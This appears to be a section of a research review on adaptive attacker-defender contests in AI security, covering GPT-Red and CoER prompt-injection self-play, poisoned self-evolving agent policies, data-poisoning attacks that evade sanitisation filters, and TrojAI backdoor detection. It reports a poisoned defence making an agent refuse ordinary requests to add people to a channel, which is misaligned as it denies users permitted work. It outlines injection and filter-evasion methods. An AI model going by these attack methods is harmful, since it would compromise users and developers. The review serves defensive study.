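If the defender blocks everything, the attacker can't tell which attempts came close. *ACEA* (2026), a testing arena for these contests, therefore scores the answer the target model would have given to a blocked attack. It also counts separately the rounds in which the defence, not the target model's own refusal, stopped the attack.

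Nearly all of this research concerns attacks on models in use. For example, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Tug-of-War (SecTOW)*, alternately trained an attacker to write jailbreaks for models that read images and a defender to refuse them. A defender can block every jailbreak by refusing all requests, so the researchers mixed an equal amount of harmless data into its training. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) addresses the same problem by rewarding the defender for helpful answers to harmless requests.

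### GPT-Red

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained a model to do this by self-play, in which an attacker and several defender models train at the same time. The attacker gets a goal, such as leaking private data, and may change one search result, email or file that the defender will read. It can test drafts on the defender before submitting a final version. The attacker earns a reward if the attack works, and the defender earns one for resisting it and finishing the user's task. With only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks.

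OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. One kind of attack disguises the attacker's instructions as the model's own reasoning. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these attacks and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. The two models differ in many other ways, so training on GPT-Red's attacks may not account for all of the improvement. But in a controlled experiment on a smaller model, self-play produced more robust defenders than training against attackers that did not learn.

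The gains partly carried over to new attacks. OpenAI kept some of the strongest attacks, several datasets and all coding-agent tasks out of training. GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50% of the attacks in each of these held-out tests, and 89% in the best one. When GPT-Red attacked it in scenarios from a 2025 red-teaming competition, fewer than 4% of attempts worked. GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack that people had written for that competition, but those people were targeting older models and could not revise their attacks.

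### CoER

In *CoER*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B. Their attacker can inject instructions several times during one task and adjust each attempt to what the defender has just done. Each side also trains against saved earlier versions of the other, which helps the defender stay resistant to old attacks. In a final step, the saved attackers targeted two stronger models, and the researchers fine-tuned the defender on examples in which those models had finished the task safely. The table shows how often attacks succeeded.

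| Test | Before training | After co-evolution | After the final step |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoER's own adaptive attacker | 41.3% | 25.8% | 0.2% |
| InjecAgent, an outside benchmark, harder version | 22.7% | 17.4% | 2.0% |
| AgentLAB, an outside benchmark, with GPT-5.4 as the attacker | 37.4% | 15.8% | 14.1% |

On CoER's own test, training against fixed attacks cut the attack success rate to 31.0%, and co-evolution alone did only moderately better. But co-evolution also made the final step, fine-tuning on safe examples, more effective. Without co-evolution, fine-tuning on the same number of safe examples left the rate at 15.0%. The share of tasks the defender finished safely under attack rose from 39.6% to 76.2%, so it did not lower the rate by refusing to work.

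A defender that almost always stops the attacker it trained against can still be substantially weaker against others. Zhang and colleagues froze the finished defender and kept training the attacker, which still succeeded in at most 0.59% of cases. That attacker had started from the same base model as the defender and had already trained in the same contest. GPT-5.4, which had a different base model and had not trained in the contest, succeeded 14.1% of the time.

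### When a defence learns the wrong lesson

A defence that learns from attacks lets the attacker influence what it learns. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (Noor and Jiang, 2026) tested this on SED, a defence that analyses successful attacks on an agent and writes rules to prevent them. The attack used a hidden instruction to make the agent add an outsider to a private channel in a simulated Slack workspace. SED recognised the attack, but often wrote a rule so broad that the agent refused ordinary requests to add or invite people. Over ten runs, the agent completed 18 of 50 such requests, compared with all 50 without the attack. The defended agent still blocked the original type of injection in all 60 trials.

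The attack works only if the agent falls for the first injection, and three newer models that Noor and Jiang tried did not. Testing each new rule on legitimate requests before saving it also prevented many, but not all, of the refusals. SED stores rules and doesn't change a model's weights, so the attack is not data poisoning in the narrow sense. But a fine-tuning service that retrains its data filter on the attacks it catches could run a similar risk of rejecting honest customers' data.

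### Adaptive attacks on training data

Researchers studied adaptive data poisoning attacks well before language models became popular. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) studied five data sanitisation filters, which remove unusual examples before training. None of the existing attacks they tried got past the filters, mostly because those attacks were designed without any defence in mind.

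They then designed attacks to get past the filters. Some filters judge an example by its distance from its neighbours, so poisoned examples placed close together can look normal. For filters that are harder to influence, they calculated which examples would do the most damage while still passing the filter. Adding 3% poisoned data raised a spam classifier's error rate from 3% to 24% and a film review classifier's from 12% to 29%. Both were simple linear classifiers, and the attacker knew the clean data, the training procedure and the test set.

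In *Poisoning Attacks with Generative Adversarial Nets* (2019), a generator produces poisoned data while a second network learns to distinguish it from clean data. The attacker uses the second network to train the generator, so it only stands in for a real defender. In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022) treated poisoning as a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds, and generated tens of thousands of poisoned examples at once.

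Recent studies usually let only one side adapt, and only once. *Probe before You Talk* (2025) presents a defence that detects a trigger by its effect on a model's refusal of a particular harmful request. When the attacker knew that request, the defence's detection score fell to 42%, below the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers consider this attacker unrealistic because a defender can choose from a practically endless number of requests.

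Sun and colleagues tested their audit, which looks for phrases that recur in a model's answers, against an attacker who knew roughly how it worked and varied the planted wording. They kept the audit the same throughout. In six of twelve poisoned models, the phrase that had been the strongest clue no longer recurred often enough to count. In another five, only a weaker clue replaced it.

In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026), the attacker altered the labels of training images to get past one of two audits, and the defender then responded by switching to the other. The switch made no measurable difference to the attack's success score, which went from 13.8% to 15.8% in one case and from 24.2% to 22.2% in the other.

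The longest series of rounds was TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme that began in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes how government testers produced clean and backdoored models, and research teams submitted detectors to run on models the teams had never seen. The organisers tried to make each round harder. However, people ran both sides, and the testers were studying what makes backdoors hard to find rather than trying to beat a particular detector.

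TrojAI's detectors often overfitted to a single round. In a round on language models, the top four detectors made no mistakes on the official test set, where every backdoor worked more than 95% of the time. Reese and colleagues then ran them on a small set of models, 12 of which had less reliable backdoors. The detectors' scores varied widely, and the worst score was close to chance.

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have pitted an attacker who writes poisoned training data for language models against a defender who screens or audits for it, with both learning over repeated rounds. AutoBackdoor's agent revises its examples to satisfy its own quality check, and no defender responds. *When Experience Becomes a Backdoor* (2026) describes an attacker who tests poisoned tasks for self-improving agents before using them, but also without a defender who learns.

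### What each round would cost

GPT-Red can test an attack by sending it to a model and reading the response, which made it practical to train GPT-Red at a large scale, using about as much computing as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on a recent GPT-5 model. Poisoned data, by contrast, has no effect until someone trains a model on it, so each round of a poisoning contest needs at least one training run. The table compares the cost of different runs. The two pre-training figures are rough estimates that assume six operations per parameter per token, AutoBackdoor's price of about $2.50 per processor-hour, and processors running at 40% of their maximum speed.

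| Training run | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| AutoBackdoor on a model with 8 billion parameters | $0.32 |
| Average fine-tuning job in Murphy and colleagues' tests of commercial models | $50 |
| Pre-training a model with 13 billion parameters on 260 billion tokens | $110,000 |
| Pre-training a frontier model, if it takes 10²⁵ operations | $55 million |

Ten thousand AutoBackdoor runs would cost about $3,200 and use about 50 days of processor time, and many could run at once. Cost therefore doesn't explain why nobody seems to have held such a contest on small models. A company could also afford at least a few hundred rounds of a contest over fine-tuning data for a large commercial model.

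Pre-training is different because ten rounds on the frontier model in the table would cost more than half a billion dollars. Developers would have to practise on small models, and the results might not carry over to larger ones. In the pre-training experiments, larger models were more vulnerable to one kind of poison and less vulnerable to another. Attackers would also have to practise on small models, and they usually have much less money than developers.

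### Who gains from automated red teaming

One argument is that automated red teaming helps defenders more than attackers, because a developer can see the training data, the model and the logs. GPT-Red sometimes had access to the defender's complete record of a task, which an outside attacker usually doesn't. A developer can also turn every successful attack into training data. Wallace and colleagues hope this will become a "flywheel", in which each more robust model helps train a stronger attacker, and that attacker helps protect the next model. Defenders have a further advantage against data poisoning, because once a crawler has copied a poisoned page, the attacker can't change the copy, but the developer can screen it again with a better detector before training.

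The opposing argument is that a defender has to stop every attack, while an attacker needs only one success. In the CoER experiments, the attack success rate was 0.25% with one attempt per case but 4.97% when any of eight attempts could succeed. Koh and colleagues also note that the defender may not know what the attacker wants. Access to the data helps little if the defender can't recognise the poison, as with the Phantom Transfer data of Draganov and colleagues.

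The outcome depends heavily on whether the attacker can find out how the defence works. A provider can keep its tests secret and change them often, but it can't do this with a filter that it publishes or that many companies share. Koh and colleagues want defences to hold even against an attacker who knows how they work. This is the safer standard, because secrets leak and an attacker may learn a lot from which attempts fail. It also matters how hard it is to try again after a failure. Eight attempts at prompt injection may take almost no effort or money, while eight attempts at poisoning through a fine-tuning service could require eight accounts.

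Evidence from prompt injection suggests that the contest favours developers who control the model and can retrain it. GPT-5.6 and the CoER defender both became much harder to attack. There is no comparable evidence for training data poisoning, where the outcome probably depends on who is defending. A fine-tuning service has the dataset, the original model, the trained model and the customer's history, so it could make good use of an automated attacker. A company that downloads a finished model from a stranger has almost none of this. Better automated attacks could easily leave it worse off, unless someone else uses them to test the model first.

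### Publishing attack code and data

Li and colleagues present AutoBackdoor as a red-teaming tool and promise to release all its code, datasets and settings. Defenders need realistic poisoned data to develop and test their detectors, and other researchers need the code to check the results. Attackers can use the same release to save time and practise against public defences. *When Experience Becomes a Backdoor* treats its attack as realistic partly because open-source agent software lets an attacker rehearse it.

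Releasing AutoBackdoor's code probably helps attackers only modestly, since its steps are simple and the paper already describes them. Releasing a trained attacker is riskier because others can use it immediately without training their own. Zhang and colleagues write that trained models, prompts and collections of attacks from work like CoER should be released only with safeguards suited to research that can also serve attackers.

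TrojAI's testers published sets of clean and poisoned models for developing detectors, but kept the test models secret and ran the submitted detectors on government computers. A similar compromise might work for poisoned datasets. Researchers could publish those that plant harmless behaviour, such as recommending a hamburger chain, and test detectors privately on the dangerous ones.
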